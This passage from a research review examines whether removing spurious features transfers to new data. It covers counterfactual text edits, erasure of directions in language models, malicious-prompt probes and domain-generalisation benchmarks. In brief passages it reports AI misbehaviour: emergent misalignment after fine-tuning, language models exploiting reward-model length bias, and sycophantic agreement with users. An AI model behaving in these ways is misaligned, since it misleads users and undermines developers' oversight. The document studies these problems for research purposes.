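| Word substitution | 79.70% | 68.61% | 71.46% | 69.90% | 66.00% | 61.76% |
| Insertion | 67.83% | 79.30% | 70.53% | 66.31% | 55.00% | 69.75% |
| Phrase replacement | 77.14% | 76.43% | 75.31% | 71.26% | 66.75% | 70.16% |

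The model trained on insertions scored 79.30% on insertions but 55.00% on negation, where the model trained on unedited data scored 69.25%. The negation test has only 80 examples, so the difference is about 11 examples. The model trained on insertions also did worse than the one trained on unedited data on substitutions, phrase replacements and quantifiers, which supports the general pattern.

Training on broader edits transferred better. Phrase replacement can change almost any part of a sentence, and models trained on it beat the baseline on substitutions, insertions and deletions. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples but included more types of edit, accuracy rose on MNLI, an inference dataset drawn from more varied sources.

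The harm also depended on the share of edits in the training data. When only 10% of 7,000 training examples were edits, the model trained on insertions scored 77.25% on negation, the same as the model trained on unedited data. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where edits made up about 7% of the training data, training on word substitutions improved accuracy on every other type of edit.

### When the edits strengthen a spurious cue

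Editing data can also strengthen a spurious link. Joshi and He found that negation words went with contradictions even more often in edited data than in the original examples, because people often turn a true hypothesis into a contradiction by adding "not". On MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited data and 55.7% after training on the same amount of edited data.

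*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) found a similar problem with the same collection of edits. It compared training on a set of 8,300 examples, some original and some edited, with training on 8,300 unedited ones. The edited set gave no better accuracy on MNLI. On examples with an irrelevant negation added, it did worse even than its 1,700 original examples alone. The edited set was also less varied because each edit repeats most of an existing sentence. It had about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set.

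Later evidence is more favourable to edited data. In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) accepted the argument about unedited features but found that edited data usually did better than the same amount of original data. This conflicts with the result of Huang and colleagues, even though both studies used RoBERTa and tested on MNLI. The difference may be due to how the models were selected, since Huang and colleagues used validation data and Fan and colleagues used training data. The amount of data may also matter, since Joshi and He found that edited data helped on MNLI below about 2,000 examples but unedited data did better above that.

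Fan and colleagues add two penalties during training so that the model also uses the reliable features that editors left unchanged. One treats the original and edited examples as two environments for invariant risk minimisation. The other makes the representations of an original and its edited version similar in the directions that do not affect the prediction. Together the penalties raised average accuracy on other datasets by 1.0 to 5.9 points, though RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI rose only from 71.0% to 72.7%. Fan and colleagues did not test separately whether the model had begun to use quantifiers, negation and other features that the edits had missed.

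## Does removing a feature inside a language model carry over to new data?

Removing a feature inside a language model can carry over to new data. In the clearest success, researchers found features for race and gender using synthetic text, then removed them while models made hiring decisions about real résumés. Removal has worked less well when the feature overlaps with information the task needs.

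Counterfactual edits change the text a model learns from, while erasure changes the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

### Directions and sparse features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token at every layer. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of these lists. To find one, researchers usually collect two sets of inputs that differ in the concept, such as long and short answers, and subtract the average activation of one set from that of the other. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives the direction $p$. To *ablate* it, they subtract the part of each activation $h$ that lies along $p$:

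$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

In a constructed example with two numbers per activation, the activations for long answers average (5, 2) and those for short answers average (2, −2). The difference is (3, 4), so $p$ is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (4, 1) has a value of 3.2 along $p$. Ablation changes it to (2.08, −1.56), which has a value of 0 along $p$.

Zero is not always neutral. In this example, long answers average 4.6 along $p$ and short ones −0.4, so ablation makes every answer resemble a short one. *Affine editing* instead moves the value to the midpoint $b$ between the two averages, here 2.1:

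$$h' = h - (p^\top h - b)\,p.$$

Both methods require someone to choose the concept first. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large set of directions without labels. It is a small network that approximates each activation $x$ as a sum:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Here the directions $v_i$ are the *sparse features*, $f_i(x)$ is how active each one is, $b$ is now a constant vector, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part the network fails to reconstruct. An L1 penalty keeps most of the $f_i(x)$ at zero for any one token, which tends to make each feature easier to interpret. Ablating a feature sets its $f_i(x)$ to zero and leaves the other terms unchanged.

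In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with 64 times as many features as there are numbers in an activation. The autoencoders still failed to reconstruct 1–15% of the variance, and ablating features does not remove anything stored in the unreconstructed part.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used sparse features to repair a classifier whose training data contained no counterexamples. They trained it on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Their method, SHIFT, has a person supply the information that such data lack:

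1. Train a linear classifier on the activations of a language model, in this case the small model Pythia-70M.
2. Estimate how much setting each sparse feature to zero would change the classifier's output, and keep the features with large effects. There were 67.
3. For each of these, read the texts in which it is most active and the words whose probability it changes most, and judge whether it is relevant to profession. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
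4. Ablate the irrelevant features.
5. Optionally, train the edited classifier further on the same biographies.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, where 50% is chance. The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
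|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The further training used the original biographies, in which gender still predicted the label perfectly, yet the classifier did not return to using gender. The ablation must therefore have left little gender information that the classifier could easily use.

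Choosing features by human judgement also compared well with choosing them using labels. When Marks and colleagues instead ablated the 55 features that most affected gender predictions in the balanced data, profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but only 62.9% in the worst group. Ablating the 55 individual neurons that most affected those predictions gave 75.5% overall and 41.5% in the worst group.

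The target data were the same kind of biographies with the correlation removed, so the experiment does not test transfer to a new domain. The researchers had also created the gender bias themselves, and someone who did not know about it might have judged the features differently.

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) ablate directions inside the model during fine-tuning. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as nulling out directions from sparse autoencoders to steer training away from misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend. In principle, this stops the model from using the unwanted directions to fit the new data, but it could still learn the same behaviour through other directions.

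Some evidence suggests that such directions recur across datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets acquired nearly the same direction for misaligned behaviour. In one model, removing a direction of this kind reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. The researchers found the direction by comparing a misaligned model with its original version, so they could only find it after the harmful training.

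### From synthetic text to real résumés

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found directions for race and gender on one dataset and tested removing them on another. The first dataset was 116 short scenarios written by a language model, such as hiring and credit decisions, in which only the person's demographic details varied. They then applied affine editing to those directions while four models decided which candidates to interview from 111 real résumés. Each résumé appeared under different names that signaled race and gender, so any difference in interview rates was due to the names.

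They made two additions to the method above. Before scaling a direction, they divided each of its components by that component's standard deviation, so that components with large values would not dominate. They also edited every token at every layer.

The résumé prompts included instructions not to discriminate. These worked in simple prompts, where racial differences in interview rates stayed below 2 percentage points. But when Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, location and culture description, the difference for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. With affine editing, the differences were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5 across the models and prompts they tested.

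The editing also worked when a college, rather than a name, signalled race. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of a college alumni group, using two historically Black colleges and two mostly white ones. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and editing with directions found from names and explicit descriptions largely removed this preference. A college also signals prestige and region, but the fact that editing with the race direction worked suggests that the models were inferring race. This is better evidence of transfer than the skin-lesion studies offer, where the intervention may have failed because the rulers were unfamiliar.

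Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In preliminary tests, setting the directions to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

These results concern equal treatment and do not show whether the models chose better candidates, because the résumés had no correct decisions to compare with. Karvonen and Marks also cite Nguyen and Tan (2025), who had less success when they erased a set of race directions from two smaller models. The erasure reduced bias by about half but generalised poorly to other prompt templates.

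### Probes that recognise the dataset

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content or text meant to override a model's instructions. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 datasets. To test transfer, Fomin trained a probe on 17 datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

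The table compares this with ordinary cross-validation, in which training and test prompts come from the same datasets.

| Language model | AUC, same datasets | AUC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe could predict the label by recognising the dataset. For example, one benign dataset consisted of company emails, which made email formatting a sign of a harmless prompt. A classifier trained to recognise the dataset from the activations was right 89.1% of the time.

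The AUC for held-out datasets combines scores from different probes, one for each dataset left out. If some probes give higher scores overall, that alone would lower the combined AUC. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applied the same approach to 29 datasets and also calculated AUC within each held-out dataset that contained both kinds of prompt. The best average was 0.918, compared with 0.998 on familiar datasets, so combining scores does not explain the whole drop.

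Fomin then tried to remove the misleading information by ablating the 16 directions that best predicted which dataset a prompt came from. This lowered overall performance on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while ablating 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. The effect ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset to a loss of 34.4 on another. Performance probably fell because the ablated directions partly overlap with those that identify malicious prompts. The ablated directions contained 9.2% of the norm of the probe's direction, compared with 0.4% for random directions.

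Six other interventions, including adversarial training and reweighting, did not close the gap either. The best result was a gain of 0.7 points.

Fomin also looked for individual sparse features that depended on one dataset. If $w_j$ is the probe's weight on feature $j$ after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is the weight without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

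For example, a feature whose weight falls from 2 to 0.3 when one dataset is left out has a retention of at most 0.15. Fomin classed 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights as shortcuts because their retention was below 0.5. Ablating all 14 lowered AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin attributes this small drop to other features compensating, which would violate the fourth condition for transfer. But the drop would also be small if the 14 features had little effect on held-out datasets to begin with, and Fomin does not claim that they caused the gap.

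### Why the source dataset matters

How the data were collected probably explains part of the difference between the résumés and the malicious prompts. Subtracting the averages of two sets of texts that differ only in a person's race largely cancels out everything else. But if all the emails are benign and all the role-play prompts are malicious, the difference between the averages includes format as well as intent.

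The tasks differ too. A model can judge a résumé without knowing the candidate's race, but the directions that identify a dataset also helped detect malicious prompts.

Other studies of probes and *steering vectors*, which are directions that researchers add to activations to encourage a behaviour, also found that transfer depends on the source data:

- Probes for whether a statement is true transferred better from word definitions than from statements about the locations of cities. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to the wider range of topics in the definitions.
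- Probes for whether a model's answer is correct transferred well between two collections of mathematics problems but not reliably from logic problems to mathematics, according to *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025).
- Steering vectors that worked well on familiar data tended to work on shifted data too. How well they worked depended mostly on the dataset, and two different language models gave similar results (*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tested four kinds of shift).

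Input format can also cause problems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations.

A probe only reads activations, so these results do not directly show whether ablating the same direction would transfer.

### Removing length bias from reward models

A *reward model* scores answers, and developers use the scores to train a language model or to choose among its answers. If the reward model favours long answers, the language model may learn to write longer answers that are no better. Fein and colleagues tried to remove this bias from five reward models.

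They took school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection and generated three answers to each: a concise correct one, a verbose correct one and an incorrect one. The concise answers averaged 171 words, the verbose ones 477 and the incorrect ones 184. To find a length direction, they subtracted the average activation for concise correct answers from the average for verbose correct answers. They then ablated that direction just before the model computes its score.

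They then tested the same direction on RewardBench2, a benchmark of varied prompts that includes safety and general chat. The mathematics gap in the table, calculated from the reported accuracies, is how much more often the model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one when the correct answer was verbose. A gap of zero means verbosity made no difference. The last two columns give the correlation between length and reward on the RewardBench2 prompts.

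| Reward model | Mathematics gap before | Gap after | New prompts: correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 points | +0.8 | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 points | −6.4 | 0.369 | 0.441 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 points | −5.5 | 0.267 | 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 points | −3.1 | 0.296 | 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 points | −3.0 | 0.465 | 0.496 |

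The removal clearly carried over to the new data for DeBERTa, the oldest model. The other four models penalised long answers in mathematics, so removing the direction made them score long answers more favourably. But on the new prompts, these models already gave longer answers higher rewards, and the removal slightly strengthened that link. Fein and colleagues report that the increase was statistically significant only for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

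They regard these increases as the intended correction of a penalty on length. That is possible, because if longer answers are better on some of the new prompts, the ideal correlation is not zero. But one cannot tell from the correlation alone whether the longer answers deserved the extra reward. A better test would compare long and short answers of equal quality on the new prompts, as the mathematics test does.

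The intervention did little harm to the models' general judgement. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

### Choosing and training with corrected rewards

Fein and colleagues also used the corrected reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. Because the choice of source dataset matters for open-ended prompts, they found a new length direction using 293 prompts from AlpacaEval and tested it on 512 others. The average strength of the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. This shows that the correction carries over to new prompts from the same collection, but not that it carries over from mathematics to open-ended questions.

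On held-out mathematics problems, the average accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected rewards. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) did, using a different method that suppresses the bias while training the reward model. After adjusting for answer length, evaluators preferred the resulting language models more often. The reward model improved on difficult prompts, but suppressing the bias seemed to hurt it on easy ones, where simple cues often suffice.

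Ablating a single direction worked poorly for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. On one set of questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted a user's wrong suggestion in 36.5% of the cases that it judged correctly without a suggestion. Ablating an agreement direction reduced this to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often a correct suggestion helped on questions that the model got wrong by itself, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The ablation evidently removed useful agreement along with harmful agreement.

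## Do scores on domain generalisation benchmarks show that the right factor was removed?

Scores on domain generalisation benchmarks usually do not show whether a method removed the right factor. Most of these benchmarks measure accuracy in a new domain without identifying what makes that domain difficult. A method can therefore raise the score without removing any factor, and completely removing a factor can leave the score unchanged.

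### How a benchmark produces a score

A domain generalisation benchmark contains several versions of the same task, called domains. PACS, for example, has seven classes of object in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a model on three of these domains, test it on the fourth, and repeat this with each domain as the target. They usually report the average accuracy.

Every method has settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty, and there is no target data to choose them with. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed that offers three ways to choose:

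- *Training-domain validation* sets aside part of each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy there. This assumes that the target resembles the training domains.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains without one of the training domains, tests on it, and repeats this for the others. This assumes that the target differs from the training domains roughly as they differ from one another.
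- *Test-domain validation* picks the model with the highest accuracy on data from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark.

This choice can decide whether an intervention appears to work. In the coloured digits, the link between colour and label reverses in the target. Under either of the first two procedures, a model that uses colour would score 85% and a model that uses shape would score 75%, so only the oracle would select the shape model, which is the one that works in the target.

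### How ERM compares with specialised methods

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared carefully tuned ERM with the best results that other researchers had published.

| Dataset | Best earlier result | Tuned ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home (65 classes of household and office objects) | 65.5% | 67.5% |

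This comparison favours ERM, because most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used a smaller network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore also ran ERM and eight specialised methods with the same networks and data augmentation. They tried 20 random settings per method and target domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. None of the specialised methods, which included group DRO, invariant risk minimisation and several methods that make representations similar across domains, clearly beat ERM.

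ERM is still a strong baseline in 2026, although some methods now do better. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies on PACS of 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for invariant risk minimisation and 83.5% for CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains. Fishr, which makes the training gradients vary by similar amounts in each domain, reached 85.5%.

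*High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that averaging the parameters or the predictions of several networks also outperforms ERM on these benchmarks. Neither technique targets a spurious feature, so these gains are not evidence that the combined model ignores one.

Other gains depend on how researchers train or select the models. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average improvements of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets when the main network is frozen. When researchers fine-tuned the whole network and used photographs from PACS as the target, its method scored 95.0% and ERM scored 95.1%. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports first or second place on the real datasets, but its main comparison uses the target domain to select models.

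Reviews of the field reach similar conclusions. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) cites ERM++, an improved version of ERM, as evidence that rankings depend on the whole training procedure. ERM++ warms up the classifier, controls the fine-tuning and averages parameters, but adds no new objective for handling domains.

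### Two explanations for the missing gains

One explanation is that the interventions fail. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) supports this, arguing that removal is easier when the spurious signal is simple and changes a lot between environments, as with coloured digits. The shifts in DomainBed's other datasets tend to be subtler and involve many dimensions, which makes them harder to learn from.

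The other explanation is that the benchmarks contain no shift that would lower ERM's accuracy for using spurious features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this is true of many popular benchmarks, which they call misspecified. A model that ignores the spurious feature has no advantage on such a benchmark, even if it would be much safer elsewhere.

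Their main evidence is a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that researchers plot each model as a point, with its accuracy on source data on one axis and its accuracy on target data on the other. On many datasets, the points lie close to a rising line, so the models that do best in the source also do best in the target. This is surprising if the best source models do well by using spurious features that fail in the target.

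Similarly, earlier work on tabular data about people had found that models using every available feature predicted better in new domains than models using only the supposed causes of the outcome. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined three of the datasets where this gap was largest. Many of the non-causal features kept almost the same relation to the outcome across domains, while the relation changed most for several of the supposed causes. A feature can be reliable without being a cause, as when a symptom predicts an illness equally well in two hospitals.

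### When removing a spurious cue raises the score

According to an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), a benchmark is useful only if the spurious correlation reverses in the target or its signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise. The paper shows how weak the signal must be in a simple linear case.

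Let the label $y$ be 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with both equally common. A shape score averages $ay$ everywhere. A background score averages $by$ in the source and $b'y$ in the target, where $a$ and $b$ are positive. Both scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and their errors are independent. The best source classifier gives shape a weight of $a$ and background a weight of $b$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy is

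$$\text{source: } \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\right), \qquad \text{target: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{a^2+b\,b'}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\right).$$

A classifier that uses only shape has an accuracy of $\Phi(a)$ in both places. Removing the background therefore improves target accuracy exactly when

$$b' < \frac{a}{b}\left(\sqrt{a^2+b^2}-a\right).$$

For $a = 0.75$ and $b = 1$, the right-hand side is 0.375. In the source, the classifier that uses both cues is right 89.4% of the time, and the one that uses shape alone is right 77.3% of the time.

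| Background signal in the target ($b'$) | Target accuracy, both cues | Target accuracy, shape only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 89.4% | 77.3% |
| 0.5 | 80.2% | 77.3% |
| 0.375 | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| 0 (no link) | 67.4% | 77.3% |
| −1 (reversed) | 36.3% | 77.3% |

In the second row, the background has lost half its signal, yet a method that removes it perfectly scores 2.9 points below ERM. More noise can also satisfy the condition for removal to help. If the background's average stays at 1, this happens once its standard deviation in the target exceeds about 1.94.

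The same case shows when accuracy on the line fails. Suppose several models give shape the same weight but give background different weights $t$, from 0 to $b$. Source accuracy rises with $t$ throughout, but target accuracy rises only until $t = b'$ and then falls. If the link between background and label is unchanged in the target, both accuracies rise together. If the link vanishes or reverses, target accuracy falls as $t$ and source accuracy rise.

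However, the line can rise even when the spurious cue is harmful, because the models may differ mainly in how well they recognise shape. In the linear case with $b' = 0$, raising $a$ from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the accuracy of the classifier with both cues from 86.8% to 96.4% in the source and from 58.8% to 89.4% in the target, yet removing the background would still improve target accuracy throughout this range. The plot is therefore informative only if it includes models that rely on the spurious cue to different degrees.

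### Which benchmarks meet the condition

Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the datasets they examined from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of more realistic tasks. However, the pattern was not a safe guide for some of the data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. The researchers also found spurious correlations to be a concern in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments.

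A benchmark can also meet the condition in only some of its domains. In the standard coloured digits benchmark, colour has a similar link with the label in two domains and the opposite link in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that baseline methods had high accuracy in the first two and poor accuracy in the third. Adding a fourth domain like the first two left a large difference in accuracy between the worst and the median domain. Adding one with the opposite link made the difference much smaller, because the training data then always included at least one domain with the opposite link.

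An average over these domains combines targets where using colour helps with one where it hurts. For a similar reason, Salaudeen and colleagues advise against relying on averages across datasets. They also suggest building benchmarks around events that change correlations naturally, such as a pandemic.

They explain why a successful intervention might not improve scores, but they do not show that the interventions succeeded. Even a benchmark that meets the condition can show little difference between methods. In the coloured-digit experiments in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, invariant risk minimisation beat ERM by 72% to 69% with 500 training examples, but only by 91% to 90% with 2,000. A method that ignored colour completely reached 93% with the larger set, so ERM had left little room for improvement.

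### Finding where a model fails

Low target accuracy can come from the representation or from the classifier on top of it, and a single score does not distinguish the two. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, split the error in the target into four parts:

1. *Underfitting* is the model's error on its training domains.
2. *Inseparability* is the extra error that remains in the target even with the best new classifier for the target, built on the same representation.
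3. *Misalignment* is the extra error when one classifier has to serve the training domains and the target.
4. *Classifier error* is what the model's actual classifier adds to that.

For example, suppose a model has an error of 2% in training. In the target domain, the best classifier for that domain has an error of 5%, the best shared classifier 8% and the model's own classifier 30%. The four parts are then 2, 3, 3 and 22 points. A different last layer would remove most of the error, so the representation already contains the information that the task needs.

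Galstyan and colleagues applied this to digits in which each domain has its own set of colours. Most methods made the training domains indistinguishable in the representation, but the new domain was still easy to tell apart from them. The digits in the new domain were also still separable from one another, but the error was usually above 80% because a classifier fitted to the training domains did not suit the new one. One method, which penalises statistical dependence between the representation and the domain, reduced the error to 9% at a suitable penalty strength.

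In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in small images of lymph node tissue, and each domain is a hospital. Inseparability was the largest part of the error among models that performed well, so the failure was mostly in the representation. Galstyan and colleagues then took a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only its last layer. The table gives the error at two hospitals that were not in the training data.

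| Training method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, whole network from a random start | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| ERM, frozen network | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| ERM, frozen network, no penalty on large weights | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| Group DRO, frozen network | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, frozen network | 14.7% | 8.1% |

Changing the network affected results at the test hospital far more than changing the method did. But the two networks had different architectures as well as different starting parameters, so the improvement can't be attributed to freezing alone. The improvement also isn't enough to identify a factor, such as tissue staining, that the first network used and the second did not.

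Accuracy at the validation hospital had almost no correlation with accuracy at the test hospital, so a developer could not have used validation accuracy to select a model for the test hospital.

### A theoretical advantage that real data did not clearly show

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, give a reason why specialised methods should do better than ERM when some training labels are wrong. They consider a linear classifier with enough parameters to memorise the training examples it would otherwise misclassify. ERM tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, and every memorised example makes the weights larger.

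Suppose that a spurious cue agrees with the correct label in a share $\gamma$ of $n$ examples, and that a share $\eta$ of the labels are flipped at random. A classifier based on reliable features has to memorise the $\eta n$ flipped examples. A classifier based on the spurious cue has to memorise every example where the cue disagrees with the recorded label, which is

$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

more. With 1,000 examples and $\gamma = 0.99$, the spurious classifier memorises 10 examples and the reliable one none if every label is correct. With 25% of labels flipped, the numbers are 255 and 250. Label noise has halved the disadvantage of the spurious solution, so ERM is more likely to choose it.

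Invariant risk minimisation and V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments, discourage this memorisation. On coloured digits, both clearly outperformed ERM as label noise increased. Results on real photographs were less consistent. The table shows worst-group accuracy on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with two environments that differ slightly in the strength of the spurious link.

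| Method | Waterbirds, original labels | Waterbirds, 10% flipped | CelebA, original labels | CelebA, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5% | 64.6% | 71.7% | 65.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.6% | 65.6% | 71.9% | 61.7% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 78.5% | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.4% |
| V-REx | 78.3% | 66.6% | 73.9% | 69.9% |

V-REx did best with flipped labels here. But with the same amount of noise, ERM did better than V-REx on both datasets when the four true groups were used as environments. On PACS and three other DomainBed datasets, V-REx and invariant risk minimisation rarely matched ERM.

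Unsuitable benchmarks do not seem to fully explain the results for Waterbirds and CelebA, because worst-group accuracy does expose reliance on the spurious cue. Qiao and Low suggest other reasons. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, so they have less time to memorise noise. In CelebA, gender may be no easier to learn than hair colour. The two environments may also be too similar, since the strength of the spurious link differed between them by less than two percentage points, compared with ten in the coloured digits.

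Qiao and Low gave each environment equal weight. With the four groups as environments, ERM was in effect trained on balanced groups, so it was not a purely untreated baseline either. Their group DRO scores were also lower than those of Sagawa and colleagues, which suggests that 20 random settings were too few to find the best version of each method.

### Controlling the factor with generated pictures

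The most direct way to make a benchmark informative about a factor is to control that factor. UrbanCars and ImageNet-W do this by editing photographs. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) does it with an image generator, which produced about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds.

In the simpler half of the benchmark, each breed has its own usual background, which appears in 97% of that breed's pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures all have the same background, whatever the breed. In the test pictures, every breed appears on a background it never had in training, usually one that was typical of another breed. In the harder half, two breeds share two backgrounds during training, and the other two breeds share two others. The pairs swap backgrounds in the test.

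The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 on two of the six versions and on average.

| Method | One background per breed, easy | Shared backgrounds, medium | Average of all six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5% | 53.1% | 70.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 75.5% | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| Group DRO | 80.6% | 61.0% | 72.6% |
| CORAL | 89.7% | 65.2% | 77.5% |

All the methods reached 98–99% on pictures distributed like the training data, so these differences did not show up in source accuracy. The ERM model's mistakes also suggested that it relied on the background. In one version, it most often mistook dachshunds for Labradors. The dachshunds in the test stood on snow, the usual background for Labradors in training.

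CORAL's lead is therefore much better evidence of reduced reliance on background than a similar lead on PACS would be. It is still indirect, because Lynch and colleagues report the pattern of mistakes only for ERM. CORAL might also have learned to recognise the breeds better. Testing both models on every breed against every background would separate the two effects. The result also depends on the network. One method had the highest average with a ResNet-18, at 71.9%, but with a ResNet-50 it was no better than ERM.

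This control makes the benchmark less realistic. Almost every training picture follows the spurious link and no test picture does, whereas a real change of location would probably be less complete. Lynch and colleagues chose the final combinations of breed and background partly by how ERM performed on them, so the size of ERM's deficit does not indicate how badly it would do on an ordinary set of photographs. An automatic captioning model removed pictures without a recognisable dog, but it may not catch a dog of the wrong breed. The generator may also draw a breed differently on snow than on sand, which would create an unplanned second cue.

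### What a score implies about one factor

A higher score on a benchmark such as PACS is weak evidence that a particular factor was removed. In the linear example with no background link in the target, removing the background raises accuracy from 67.4% to 77.3%. Keeping the background but recognising shape better, with $a = 1$ instead of 0.75, raises it almost as much, to 76.0%. Pretraining can improve shape recognition in this way, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that pretraining can also leak information about the test domain.

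If the score does not improve, the result is just as ambiguous. The method may have left the factor in place, or removed it but left the model relying on another unreliable one. It may also have removed a factor that still helps in the target domain, as in the second row of the linear example, or damaged other useful features.

A benchmark score is stronger evidence that the right factor was removed when the benchmark changes one known factor, keeps the rest of the image as similar as possible, and demonstrably lowers the accuracy of models that use that factor. If a method doesn't improve accuracy on such a benchmark, it has probably either failed to reduce the model's reliance on the factor or removed something useful as well. An improvement probably means that the model relies less on the factor in the forms that the benchmark contains. Spawrious varies backgrounds but not the rulers or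 chest drains found in hospital images, so a better score on it is not evidence that a model relies less on those.

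## What does target data add, and how can transfer be tested?

Target data can show whether a factor occurs where the model will be used, and labelled target data can show whether removing it helps there. Even without labels, target data can help a model stop using a spurious feature or learn to use it correctly, but these methods rest on assumptions that can't be fully checked with unlabelled data.

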